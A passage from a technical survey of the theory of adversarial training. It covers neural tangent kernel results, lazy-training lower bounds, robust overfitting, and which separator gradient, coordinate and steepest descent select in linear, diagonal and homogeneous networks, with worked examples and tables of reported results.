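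Fu and Wang prove only that a wide network follows the linearised one over a fixed interval from 0 to T. The required width may grow with T, so the infinite-time result is a theorem about the linearised model. The proof also assumes a twice-differentiable activation (which excludes ReLU), a smooth loss, and loss gradients whose accumulated size stays bounded during both training and the attack.

### Training the clocks directly

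If the robustness comes from the diagonal entries of Ξ, one could choose them directly instead of waiting for training to produce them. Fu and Wang's Adv-NTK method does this. It builds the infinite-width solution from one part of the data, treats the diagonal entries as trainable parameters, and adjusts them to lower the squared loss on PGD-perturbed examples from the rest of the data.

They tested it on 12,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using 10,000 to build the solution and 2,000 to tune it. They compared it with finite networks at the end of adversarial training and with the infinite-width network that results from standard training. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on PGD-perturbed test images for p = ∞ and ε = 4/255.

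| Architecture | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinite width, standard training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 30.6 | 9.9 | 27.4 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 28.7 | 16.2 | 29.0 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 18.3 | 5.0 | 29.3 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 |

Adv-NTK improves greatly on the standard infinite-width solution. Its wins over adversarial training at ten layers are less meaningful, because the finite networks there scored 10.0%, which is chance level with ten classes, and had evidently failed to train. Adv-NTK never beat the best checkpoint from a finite network's adversarial training run. Fu and Wang tentatively attribute this to the nonlinearity of finite networks.

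These results support the idea that the clocks can encode robustness, but they are weaker evidence that real networks degenerate. A fully degenerate three-layer network should end up near the 9.9% robust accuracy of standard training, but the adversarially trained one finished at 30.6%. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 26.9% with adversarial training and 2.8% with standard training. Robust accuracy declined late in most runs, but it stopped far short of the predicted limit.

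### How robust the clean limit is

Even complete degeneration would be harmless if the function that standard training reaches were robust. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study that function for regression with noisy labels. No adversary takes part in training. It appears only at test time, when it may move an input X by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, and the adversarial risk is

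E[ max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ ε of |f̂(x′) − f*(X)|² ],

where f̂ is the learned function, f* is the true one, and the average runs over training sets and test inputs. The inputs fill the cube [0, 1]^d with a density bounded above and away from zero, and d stays fixed as n grows.

The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any learning method can guarantee over a class of true functions. Hou and colleagues take the class to be a ball in a Sobolev space, which contains functions with β derivatives of bounded mean-square size, where β may be a fraction. Up to constants, the minimax adversarial risk is

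ε^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The second term is the usual error in learning from n noisy examples. More data cannot remove the first term, because the true function varies within the adversary's reach. With one input variable, β = 1 and 1,000 examples, the second term is 0.01, so a radius well below 0.1 adds little to the risk.

For β > d/2, standard training by gradient flow on a sufficiently wide ReLU network attains this rate if it stops at time t = n^((d+1)/(2β+d)). Stopping then keeps the norm of the learned function bounded, which limits how much the output can vary over a short distance. This stopping time depends on β, which a practitioner would not normally know.

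The minimum-norm interpolator does much worse. Suppose the label noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the radius ε may shrink with n, but slowly enough that nε^d still goes to infinity. The adversarial risk is then at least of order σ² log(nε^d), which diverges. The proof uses only the fact that the function fits every label. A ball of radius ε around a test input contains about nε^d training inputs, and the adversary can move the test input onto the one with the most extreme noise. This lower bound grows slowly because the largest of 1,000 Gaussian draws is typically about 3.2σ, and the largest of a million is only about 4.9σ.

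The same lower bound holds at any finite time beyond n^(6/d + 1). In the example with one input variable, the good stopping time is 100 and the bound takes effect at 10²¹. The theory does not establish when the damage begins between those times. In simulations of the exact kernel dynamics, Hou and colleagues found that adversarial risk first fell and then rose on synthetic data with one and five input variables and on a medical dataset with ten. It rose steeply with one variable and levelled off at a high value in the other two cases.

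A kernel interpolator can have low clean error and still have high adversarial risk. Adding a very narrow spike to the NTK gives a kernel whose interpolator converges to a smooth true function in ordinary mean-square error, because the spikes that fit the noise occupy almost no volume. But an adversary can move inputs onto those spikes, and Hou and colleagues prove that the adversarial risk diverges at the same logarithmic rate.

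These results cannot be combined with degeneration to show that long adversarial training must end in a non-robust interpolator, because one theory sends the input dimension to infinity and the other fixes it. The divergence result also needs many training points within the adversary's reach. With ten input variables and ε = 0.1, nε^d exceeds 1 only when n exceeds ten billion, and no realistic image dataset meets the requirement. The convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues assumes the opposite, that training inputs lie more than 2ε apart. The mechanism is plausible for noisy, low-dimensional data, but it cannot explain robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

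### Small perturbations that defeat every lazy network

Another result seems to contradict the convergence theorems. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) considers two-layer networks of width m, with inputs of length 1. The scaling and fixed output weights are the same as in the near-convexity argument above, but the units are ReLUs and the initial weights are standard normal. The paper's lazy regime contains every network in which each unit's weight vector lies within C₀/√m of its initial value, for some constant C₀.

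They prove that, for any given input, with high probability over the initial weights, a single gradient step of length order 1/√d flips the prediction of every network in this set. Every such network therefore has a robust test error of at least 90% at a radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, for any data distribution on the sphere. This holds however the network was trained, including by adversarial training.

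At initialisation, the output is of order 1, while its gradient with respect to the input has length of order √d. Moving the input a few multiples of 1/√d against the gradient therefore changes the output by more than its own size. Training within the lazy regime can shift the output only by a constant, and it leaves the gradient at least √d/4 long. It remains to show that the gradient stays nearly constant over such a short step, despite the kinks in ReLU.

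That last part requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants. With those constants set to 1, no width satisfies both limits until d reaches about three million. For CIFAR-10, the width would have to be at least about 230 million and at most about 960. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem may apply at smaller dimensions, but as stated it guarantees nothing about networks for ordinary images.

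This theorem seems to conflict with proofs by Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues that adversarial training reaches low surrogate loss near initialisation. Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier work bounds only training error, and suggest that Gao and colleagues may be wrong to assume a robust network exists. But the distinction between training and test error cannot resolve the conflict, because the theorem holds for any input chosen before the random initialisation, including training inputs. The radii do not resolve it either, because 1/√d is about 0.018 for CIFAR-10 and Zhang and colleagues had radii up to 0.05 in mind, also for inputs of length 1.

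The difference lies mostly in how far the weights may move. Gao and colleagues let the distance r depend on the data and the perturbation sets, so it can grow with the dimension, whereas C₀ cannot. Zhang and colleagues allow even more movement. When rescaled to standard normal initial weights, their bound allows each weight vector to move by r/m^(1/6), which is far more than C₀/√m for large m. Their scaling also makes the initial output and the steep random gradient shrink as the network widens. They construct their robust network explicitly, so a robust fit exists near initialisation under their definition of "near". Wang and colleagues rule one out only under a stricter definition.

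In their own experiments, they used PGD to train networks to separate handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, projecting the weights back into the lazy regime after each step. With 1,000 hidden units and C₀ = 10, the networks were robust to perturbations with a radius below about 5/√d, but robust test accuracy fell to zero just above it. They then fixed the radius at 0.2 with d = 784 and varied how far the weight vectors could move. The networks went from zero robust accuracy to complete robustness against PGD once the vectors could move slightly more than 25/√m. For 1,000 units that distance is about 0.8, and each vector starts with a length of about 28, so a robust network for this easy task needed weight changes of only about 3%.

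### What happens to the kernel in finite networks

All of this theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training. One can test this in a finite network by recomputing the kernel matrix from the current weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) did so in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* for ResNet-18, a standard image network, over 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After every epoch, they computed the kernel on 500 images and measured its change from the previous epoch as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two kernels.

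The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, then hardly changed until epoch 100, when the schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth. It then changed sharply again. Standard training and several forms of adversarial training followed this pattern. The fixed-kernel theory describes at best the middle phase, and even there a small change per epoch could add up over 90 epochs.

Two studies from 2022 had already examined these kernels. Li and colleagues report that Loo and colleagues found adversarial training drives the kernel to a different, more robust one, and does so faster than standard training. Loo and colleagues also reported that robust networks have a higher effective rank, which measures how evenly the kernel spreads its weight over its eigenvectors. Li and colleagues saw the same difference over the first 100 epochs, the period Loo and colleagues had measured, but after the learning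 rate fell, networks from standard and PGD training had similar effective ranks. They conclude that effective rank does not indicate robustness.

In the other study, Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel to examine which features a network uses. According to the same account, adversarial examples computed from the kernel alone also fooled the networks, and the kernel's spectrum helped separate robust features from useful but non-robust ones. A kernel can therefore capture much of a network's vulnerability even if it changes during training.

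Adversarial training appears to matter most during the late change in the kernel. Li and colleagues found that different training methods produced nearly the same kernel until epoch 100 and diverged only afterwards. They therefore trained on clean images up to that point and switched to PGD for the rest. This cut the training time from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds, and they report no loss of clean or robust accuracy. If most of the robustness comes from a phase in which the kernel is changing, a theory with a fixed kernel leaves out much of how the network becomes robust. However, the switch coincided with the drop in the learning rate, so the experiment cannot show whether the changing kernel or the smaller steps made the late phase so effective.

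## Which separator adversarial training selects in linear classification

A linear classifier's kernel stays fixed during training because its features are the inputs themselves. If a linear classifier can fit the data robustly, adversarial training by gradient descent under exponential or logistic loss turns its weights toward the direction with the largest robust margin. In the earlier example with a wedge of robust fits, that direction is (1, 0).

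### When the loss has a finite minimiser

Write zᵢ for yᵢxᵢ, so that w·zᵢ is positive when the classifier is right about example i. An attack multiplies every example's exponential loss by the same factor, which therefore comes out of the sum:

R(w) = exp(ε‖w‖ₚ*) L(w), where L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−w·zᵢ) is the clean loss.

Let the data margin γₚ be the largest value of minᵢ w·zᵢ over all w with ‖w‖ₚ* = 1. This is the threshold radius from the first section.

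If ε is below γₚ, scaling up a robust separator drives the robust loss towards zero, so no finite w minimises it. Every w has at least one example with w·zᵢ ≤ γₚ‖w‖ₚ*, so the robust loss is at least (1/n) exp((ε − γₚ)‖w‖ₚ*). If ε is above γₚ, this bound grows without limit as the weights grow, so the loss reaches its minimum at some finite ŵ.

The factorisation also shows why clean training with a norm penalty gives the same ŵ, as Li and colleagues proved in their 2019 paper on separable data. Minimising R is the same as minimising its logarithm, ln L(w) + ε‖w‖ₚ*. Setting the slope of this to zero at ŵ and multiplying by L(ŵ) gives the optimality condition for

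L(w) + λ‖w‖ₚ*, with λ = ε L(ŵ).

Both terms are convex, so ŵ minimises the penalised loss. A larger radius ε gives smaller weights, and once ε reaches the p-norm of the average zᵢ, the minimiser is w = 0, which cannot distinguish the classes.

### Why gradient descent maximises the robust margin

Below the data margin, the loss alone does not determine the direction. Let γ̃ be the largest robust margin at Euclidean norm 1,

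γ̃ = max over ‖w‖₂ = 1 of (minᵢ w·zᵢ − ε‖w‖ₚ*),

and let ũ be the unit vector that attains it. Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges in direction to ũ. Tsilivis and colleagues give a short proof for gradient flow, which is simplest when training starts from w = 0, where R = 1.

The first step is to bound the length of the gradient from below. The negative gradient of R is an average of the perturbed zᵢ, each weighted by its current loss. Since ũ gives every perturbed example an output of at least γ̃, moving along ũ would lower R at a rate of at least γ̃R. The length of the gradient is therefore at least γ̃R.

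Under gradient flow, the weights move at speed ‖∇R‖₂ while R falls at the rate ‖∇R‖₂². So ln(1/R) rises by ‖∇R‖₂/R, which is at least γ̃, for each unit of distance travelled. The distance travelled is at least ‖w‖₂, which gives

ln(1/R(w)) ≥ γ̃‖w‖₂.

Finally, no single example can have a loss above nR, so the smallest perturbed output is at least ln(1/R) − ln n. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ shows that the robust margin at norm 1 is at least

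γ̃ − (ln n)/‖w‖₂.

As the loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit and the robust margin converges to its maximum, γ̃. With the Euclidean norm, only one weight direction attains this maximum, so the direction of the weights converges to it.

We can restate the result as a minimum-norm problem. Scale each robust separator so that its smallest perturbed output is exactly 1. The one with the largest margin is then the shortest, so gradient descent selects the direction of the solution to

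minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to w·zᵢ − ε‖w‖ₚ* ≥ 1 for every i.

For p = 2, the adversary lowers the margin of every unit vector by the same ε, so adversarial training selects the same separator as clean training. For p = ∞, it lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The ℓ1 norm of a unit vector ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √d, when all weights have equal size. This shifts the selection towards sparse separators, though the margin that gradient descent maximises is still normalised by the Euclidean norm.

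### Steepest descent in other norms

The Euclidean norm in this result comes from the algorithm. Among steps of a given Euclidean length, a gradient step reduces the loss most, to first order. Steepest descent in other norms gives other methods, such as coordinate descent for the ℓ1 norm, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, and sign descent for the ℓ∞ norm, which changes every weight by the same amount.

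Tsilivis and colleagues prove the theorem for steepest descent in any norm ‖·‖ᵣ with r ≥ 1. If a linear classifier can fit the dataset robustly at radius ε in the p-norm, steepest descent with infinitesimal steps on the robust exponential loss drives the robust margin, measured at ‖w‖ᵣ = 1, to its largest possible value from any starting point. The proof is the one above, with distance measured in the r-norm and gradients in its dual. For r = 1 or r = ∞, several directions can tie for the largest margin, and the theorem does not determine which of them training approaches.

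The algorithm's norm and the adversary's norm then combine in a simple way. Let γ̃ now denote the largest robust margin at ‖w‖ᵣ = 1. By definition every w satisfies

minᵢ w·zᵢ ≤ γ̃‖w‖ᵣ + ε‖w‖ₚ*,

with equality for the selected direction. That direction therefore solves

minimise ‖w‖ᵣ + λ‖w‖ₚ* subject to w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for every i,

where λ = ε/γ̃. Li and colleagues found this form for gradient descent, and Tsilivis and colleagues extended it to the other methods. The constraints now involve only the clean data, and the adversary acts through a second norm in the objective. As ε rises, γ̃ falls, so λ grows from zero towards infinity as the radius approaches the data margin. Close to that limit the adversary's norm dominates. At the data margin itself, Tsilivis and colleagues show that every separator that survives the attack is a maximum-margin separator for every r, so the choice of algorithm stops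 mattering.

If r = p*, the two norms are the same and the selected direction does not depend on ε, so in a linear model adversarial training changes the direction an algorithm selects only when the algorithm's norm does not match the attack. In *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, Faghri, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) show that clean training with coordinate descent reaches the linear classifier with the largest margin against ℓ∞ perturbations. Gradient descent does the same for ℓ2 perturbations, and sign descent for ℓ1. The result covers linear models without an offset, and one has to know the attack's norm in advance to choose the algorithm.

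### A two-point example

Suppose the training set is the point (2, 1), labelled +1, and its mirror image (−2, −1), labelled −1. Both have zᵢ = (2, 1). Under ℓ∞ perturbations, a weight vector with nonnegative entries has a smallest perturbed output of

2w₁ + w₂ − ε(w₁ + w₂) = (2 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂.

Among vectors w of Euclidean norm 1, this is largest when w points along (2 − ε, 1 − ε), as long as ε is below 1. Gradient descent adds a multiple of this vector at each step after the first. When ε is 1 or more, the second entry is zero or negative, so the best direction is (1, 0). A negative w₂ would lower the output further.

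The ℓ∞ margin of a classifier here is (2w₁ + w₂)/(|w₁| + |w₂|), the largest perturbation radius at which it still classifies both points correctly.

| Training radius ε | Weight λ on the ℓ1 norm | Direction from gradient descent | Its ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.59 | (5, 1) | 1.83 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | (1, 0) | 2 |

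Coordinate descent selects (1, 0), with the full margin of 2, at every radius below 2, including zero, because its norm already matches the attack. Gradient descent selects (1, 0) only when the adversary's radius is at least 1. At ε = 0.5 it selects (3, 1), which is only part of the way to (1, 0) but is comfortably robust at that radius. At ε = 2 the adversary can cancel the first coordinate, so the robust loss can no longer fall below 1. For any larger radius, the minimiser is w = 0.

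Under ℓ2 perturbations, gradient descent selects the direction (2, 1) at every radius below the data margin of √5 ≈ 2.24. This direction has the largest ℓ2 margin but, as the table shows, not the largest ℓ∞ margin.

The coordinate descent theorem depends more on infinitesimal steps than the gradient descent theorem does. Suppose that ε = 1.6 and the software sets the slope of |w₂| to zero at w₂ = 0. After a first step along w₁, the gradient entries for w₁ and w₂ are proportional to 0.4 and 1, so coordinate descent updates w₂ next. The entry for w₂ then has size 0.6 while w₂ is positive, and 2.6 if a step overshoots below zero. Both exceed 0.4, so ordinary coordinate descent moves w₂ back and forth and never returns to w₁. Steepest flow avoids this by using the smallest subgradient at w₂ = 0. This may partly explain why Tsilivis and colleagues found coordinate descent hard to run at large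 radii.

### How quickly the direction settles

With constant steps, clean training approaches its limiting direction at a rate of only 1/log t. The bound on the robust margin suggests a similar rate for adversarial training, because the shortfall is at most (ln n)/‖w‖₂ and the weights typically grow only logarithmically. Li and colleagues prove such a rate for general ℓp perturbations, showing that with a constant step size, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between w and ũ shrinks like log n/log t.

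For ℓ2 perturbations they found a way to speed this up. The part of w at right angles to ũ stays bounded during training, so the angle closes as fast as w grows. Since γ̃ = γ₂ − ε in this case, reaching a robust loss R requires weights of length roughly ln(1/R)/(γ₂ − ε). A radius just below the data margin therefore forces the weights to grow much longer before the loss becomes small. The price is slower progress on the robust loss, whose bound after t steps of size α is of order log²t/(tα(γ₂ − ε)²). Li and colleagues balance the two effects by choosing

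γ₂ − ε = √(n^(1+1/a) log T/(αT)),

where T is the planned number of steps and a is a constant that describes the arrangement of the training points closest to the boundary. With this choice, 1 minus the cosine falls like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

The tuning condition requires the trainer to know γ₂, and finding γ₂ amounts to solving the maximum-margin problem that training was meant to solve. If the radius is slightly too large, the loss has a finite minimiser. The condition also requires many steps. Li and colleagues scale inputs to length at most 1, so γ₂ and a are at most 1. With 100 examples, n^(1+1/a) is then at least 10,000, and the required gap is smaller than the data margin only after more than 100,000 steps. If ε stays fixed as training continues, the guarantee is again logarithmic.

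With the tuned radius, adversarial training also lowers the clean loss faster than clean training does. Li and colleagues bound the clean loss by roughly exp(−√T), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, compared with 1/T for clean gradient descent. They saw the same effect in an experiment on four points in the plane, with ε at 95% of the data margin and 25,000 steps. The factor exp(ε‖w‖₂) in the robust loss also multiplies the gradient, so the adversary in effect raises the step size as the weights grow. Li and colleagues note that normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient of the clean loss, converges at a similar rate without an adversary.

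A classifier can reach a useful margin long before it approaches the best one. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, therefore ask how long training takes to reach an ℓ2 margin of ε, the radius used in training. A version based on the perceptron, an early algorithm that updates only on examples it gets wrong, gives the cleanest answer. It updates whenever the attack defeats the current classifier on some example. If inputs have length at most 1, each update raises the component of w along the maximum-margin direction by at least γ₂ − ε, and raises ‖w‖₂² by at most (1 + ε)². After N updates, N(γ₂ − ε) can be no larger than √N(1 + ε), so

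N ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ₂ − ε))².

For γ₂ = 1, this bound allows at most 9 updates at ε = 0.5 and 361 at ε = 0.9. For logistic loss and a constant step size, Charles and colleagues prove that adversarial gradient descent lowers the robust loss at a rate of ln²t/t and reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps polynomial in n and 1/(γ₂ − ε).

Clean gradient descent can take exponentially long to reach a given margin. Charles and colleagues give an example with a single positive point (1, 0) and training started at (0, c). The clean gradient never changes the second weight, so the margin improves only as the first weight grows relative to c, and the first weight grows only like ln t. They state that a margin of ε takes at least exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps. This overstates the time, since the exact dynamics give about exp(cε/√(1 − ε²)), but that is still exponential in c. For c = 5 and ε = 0.9 it is about 30,000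 steps. Training against an ℓ2 adversary avoids the delay because the perturbation always points against the weight vector w, which shrinks the second weight directly. Starting from zero also avoids it, so the example concerns recovery from a bad start more than clean training in general.

Fitting every accumulated adversarial example guarantees little about the margin unless one also specifies how the learner chooses among the separators that fit them. Charles and colleagues consider a procedure that keeps all past adversarial examples and, in each round, replaces the classifier with any separator that fits them all. On two mirrored points in d dimensions, an unlucky choice of separators can keep the margin small for a number of rounds exponential in d. This is possible because high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are far apart, and ruling out one leaves the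 others available.

In experiments on synthetic points in the plane and on two species from the Iris flower dataset, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of ε and then slowed down. This matches the theory, which guarantees fast progress to ε but only logarithmic progress beyond it.

That slowness comes from the step size. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, 2023) let the step grow in inverse proportion to the loss. They treat training as a game in which one player picks the weights, another decides how much each example counts, and n more pick the perturbations. They then derive rates from the players' regret. These rates bound how far the robust margin falls short of its maximum, whereas those of Li and colleagues concern the angle.

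| Adversarial training method | Perturbation norm | Error after T steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant steps | general ℓp | log n/log T | Li and colleagues |
| Gradient descent, constant steps, ε tuned to T | ℓ2 | about 1/√T | Li and colleagues |
| Normalised gradient descent | ℓp, 1 < p ≤ 2 | log n/T | Wang and colleagues |
| Accelerated gradient descent | ℓp, 1 < p ≤ 2 | log n/T² | Wang and colleagues |
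| Accelerated gradient descent | ℓp, 2 < p < ∞ | log n/T | Wang and colleagues |

The fastest of these rates match the best known rates for clean data, so an adversary need not slow convergence in linear classification. The faster rates do not cover p = ∞, the most common choice in practice. The error in direction is typically about the square root of the error in margin.

### Which separator does better on new data

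Since test error depends on where new data fall, some assumption about the data has to connect it to the selected norm.

Tsilivis and colleagues assume that a "teacher" vector w* labels the data, and that no perturbation of size ε ever changes the teacher's label. They then bound the robust test error of the separator with the largest robust margin. Their tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. For ℓ∞ perturbations, and leaving out constants and a term for unlucky samples, the bounds are

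- for the ℓ1 norm, ‖w*‖₁ (maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖_∞ √(ln d) + ε)/√n
- for the ℓ2 norm, ‖w*‖₂ (maxᵢ‖xᵢ‖₂ + ε√d)/√n.

The factor √d appears in the second bound because the ℓ1 norm, which determines how much damage the adversary can do, can be up to √d times the ℓ2 norm. Limiting the ℓ2 norm therefore limits this damage poorly in high dimensions. Earlier work generally recommended regularising with the dual norm of the attack, here ℓ1. But the bounds also contain the norm of the teacher, which depends on the problem.

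Tsilivis and colleagues consider four cases. A dense vector has d entries of order 1, and a k-sparse vector has only k. With d = 512 and k = 4, the numerators of the two bounds are roughly as follows.

| Teacher | Inputs | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,280 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 10 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,280 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |
| Sparse | Sparse | 10 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |

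If only the teacher is sparse, the ℓ1 norm is better with or without an adversary. If both the teacher and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 norm has a small advantage on clean data that it loses as ε grows. This is the clearest case of a bias that is harmful only in adversarial training. If the teacher is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ1 bound is far worse at small radii and never better at larger ones. Matching the algorithm to the attack is then the wrong choice, even though it gives the largest ℓ∞ margin on the training set.

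These are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove which method has the lower error. With a dense teacher, they are also uninformative at realistic sample sizes. For n = 1,024 examples, 512/√n is 16, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues are therefore the better evidence. They drew data with d = 512 and between 64 and 1,024 training examples, estimated each dataset's ℓ∞ margin by running coordinate descent on clean data, and set the training radius to a fraction of that margin. They compared coordinate descent with gradient descent by the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Nearly all runs fitted the training set perfectly, so a difference in gap is essentially a difference in test accuracy. They stopped each run when the loss reached 0.001 or the run hit the step limit, so the separators only approximate the theoretical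 limits.

With a dense teacher and dense inputs, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps in clean training. In adversarial training, the robust gap of gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than that of coordinate descent when training data were scarce, although the bounds had predicted roughly equal performance. One reason to expect a mismatch is that the bounds assume a teacher with no robust test error. The simulated inputs are Gaussian, so some fall arbitrarily close to the teacher's boundary and give it some robust test error. Gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, which is a reparameterised linear model, also did much better than ordinary gradient descent.

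With a four-sparse teacher and dense inputs, coordinate descent was ahead in clean training, and its lead grew when the radius rose to a quarter of the data margin. Beyond some radius the lead shrank, as expected if both methods approach the same separator near the data margin. With a dense teacher and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage even under attack, which matches the third row of the table.

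The method with better robust accuracy sometimes had worse clean accuracy. For dense teachers and inputs, with the training radius at half the data margin, coordinate descent had a smaller robust gap than gradient descent but a larger gap on unperturbed test data.

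## Margin maximisation in nonlinear networks

A linear classifier's margin problem is convex, and gradient descent solves it. Many neural networks have a margin problem of the same form, but it is not convex because their output is not linear in the weights. For these networks, the theorems show only that training approaches a KKT point, where the first-order conditions for an optimum hold, and the margin at such a point can be far below the maximum.

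### Homogeneous networks

Let f(θ; x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x) be a two-layer ReLU network without offsets in which training adjusts both layers. Multiplying every weight by c > 0 scales both vⱼ and σ(wⱼ·x) by c, so the network's output scales by c². A network is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying every weight by c scales its output by cᵏ. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without offsets are homogeneous, with k equal to the number of weight layers.

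As in the linear case, only the direction θ/‖θ‖₂ matters once the network fits the training data. The margin of a direction is the smallest yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) when ‖θ‖₂ = 1. Maximising it is equivalent to the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, connected this problem to standard training by gradient flow. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, restate the theorem together with a later result by Ji and Telgarsky. Let L be the sum of the exponential losses over the examples. If L ever falls below 1, which implies that every prediction is correct, then L goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to that of a KKT point. At a KKT point,

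θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) = 1.

Gradient flow adds the same gradients to θ, weighted by each example's loss. As the norm of θ grows, the examples with the smallest margin dominate the sum, so if the direction of θ converges, its limit satisfies this equation.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, give a short proof that training does not reduce the margin along the way. They track a soft margin, ln(1/L)/‖θ‖₂ᵏ, which approaches the true one as the weights grow. Its numerator grows at a relative rate of ‖∇L‖₂²/(L ln(1/L)), and its denominator at a relative rate of at most k‖∇L‖₂/‖θ‖₂. Homogeneity implies θ·∇f = kf, and no example's loss exceeds L, so every yᵢ f is at least ln(1/L). Together these give

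‖θ‖₂‖∇L‖₂ ≥ −θ·∇L ≥ k L ln(1/L),

which means that the numerator grows at least as fast as the denominator.

### The adversarial version

Lv and Zhu (2022), whose first author some papers cite as Lyu, proved an adversarial counterpart. As Tsilivis and colleagues state it in *The Price of Implicit Bias*, gradient flow on the robust exponential loss converges in direction to a KKT point of

minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ) ≥ 1 for every i and every ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

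The network's output must now have the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 on every allowed perturbation of every training example. A KKT point satisfies these constraints, so the limiting network is robust on its training set, although the size of its robust margin remains uncertain.

The theorem assumes that the robust loss goes to zero. It therefore assumes, without proving, that the network can fit all the perturbation balls and that training finds such a fit. The argument relies on the exponential loss, which keeps increasing the norm of the weights after the fit and concentrates the gradient on the examples with the smallest margins, so it does not apply to squared loss.

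The theorem also requires the attack to find the exact inner maximum. The worst-case output, gᵢ(θ) = min over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ + δ), is then homogeneous in the weights, with the same degree as f. The robust loss is an ordinary exponential loss with gᵢ in place of yᵢ f, which explains why the adversarial theorem closely resembles the standard one. An inexact attack can make the surrogate loss jump, and this argument does not cover those jumps.

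The last assumption is that rescaling all the weights leaves the adversarial perturbations unchanged. Exact attacks on a homogeneous network satisfy this, apart from ties, because rescaling changes the output at every candidate input by the same factor. Not all approximate attacks do. FGSM satisfies it because it uses only the signs of the input gradient, but an attack that moved each input by a fixed multiple of the raw loss gradient would not, because that gradient depends on the scale of the weights.

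### Diagonal linear networks

Tsilivis and colleagues apply the theorem to a diagonal linear network, which computes

f(u; x) = Σⱼ (u₊ⱼ² − u₋ⱼ²) xⱼ.

This is a linear classifier with weights wⱼ = u₊ⱼ² − u₋ⱼ², and it can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary one. Its parameters have a different norm, however. The cheapest way to produce a positive wⱼ is to set u₋ⱼ to zero and u₊ⱼ to √wⱼ, which adds wⱼ to ‖u‖₂². Negative weights work the same way with the roles reversed, so the smallest ‖u‖₂² that produces w is ‖w‖₁. With zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, the margin problem is therefore equivalent to

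minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to w·zᵢ − ε‖w‖ₚ* ≥ 1 for every i.

Gradient descent on an ordinary linear classifier minimises ‖w‖₂ under the same constraints. The squared parameters therefore give gradient descent the bias of coordinate descent, which helps against ℓ∞ attacks. This is consistent with the diagonal network's advantage in the earlier simulations.

The earlier two-point example with both zᵢ = (2, 1) shows how this happens. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, ordinary gradient descent converges to the direction (3, 1). Under gradient flow in the diagonal network, each u₊ⱼ² grows in proportion to its own size, and the relative growth rates for the two coordinates are in the ratio 1.5 to 0.5. So w₂ grows only like the cube root of w₁, and the direction approaches (1, 0), which has the largest ℓ∞ margin.

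The initial scale affects how quickly this happens. When w₁ reaches 10, the robust loss is already below 10⁻⁶, but the direction is still about (6, 1) if all four parameters started at 1, compared with about (100, 1) if they started at 0.1.

The general theorem does not prove convergence to the ℓ1 minimum, because the constraints are not convex in u. If both parameters for a coordinate are zero, their gradients are zero too, so the KKT conditions hold for that coordinate even if using it would help. Tsilivis and colleagues believe one could prove global optimality for robustly separable data, but they do not do so.

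Vardi and colleagues give a counterexample in standard training for a closely related network, whose predictor is the entrywise product of two weight vectors. The training set is the single example (1, 2), labelled +1, and both weights for the second coordinate start at zero. They stay at zero, so training ends in the direction (1, 0). A predictor in this direction needs an ℓ1 norm of 1 to output 1, whereas (0, 1/2) gives the same output with norm 1/2. The problem remains with an adversary of ℓ∞ radius 0.5. To output 1 under the worst perturbation, the predictor reached from the same start needs an ℓ1 norm of 2, while the best predictor needs 2/3.

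### How far a KKT point can be from the best margin

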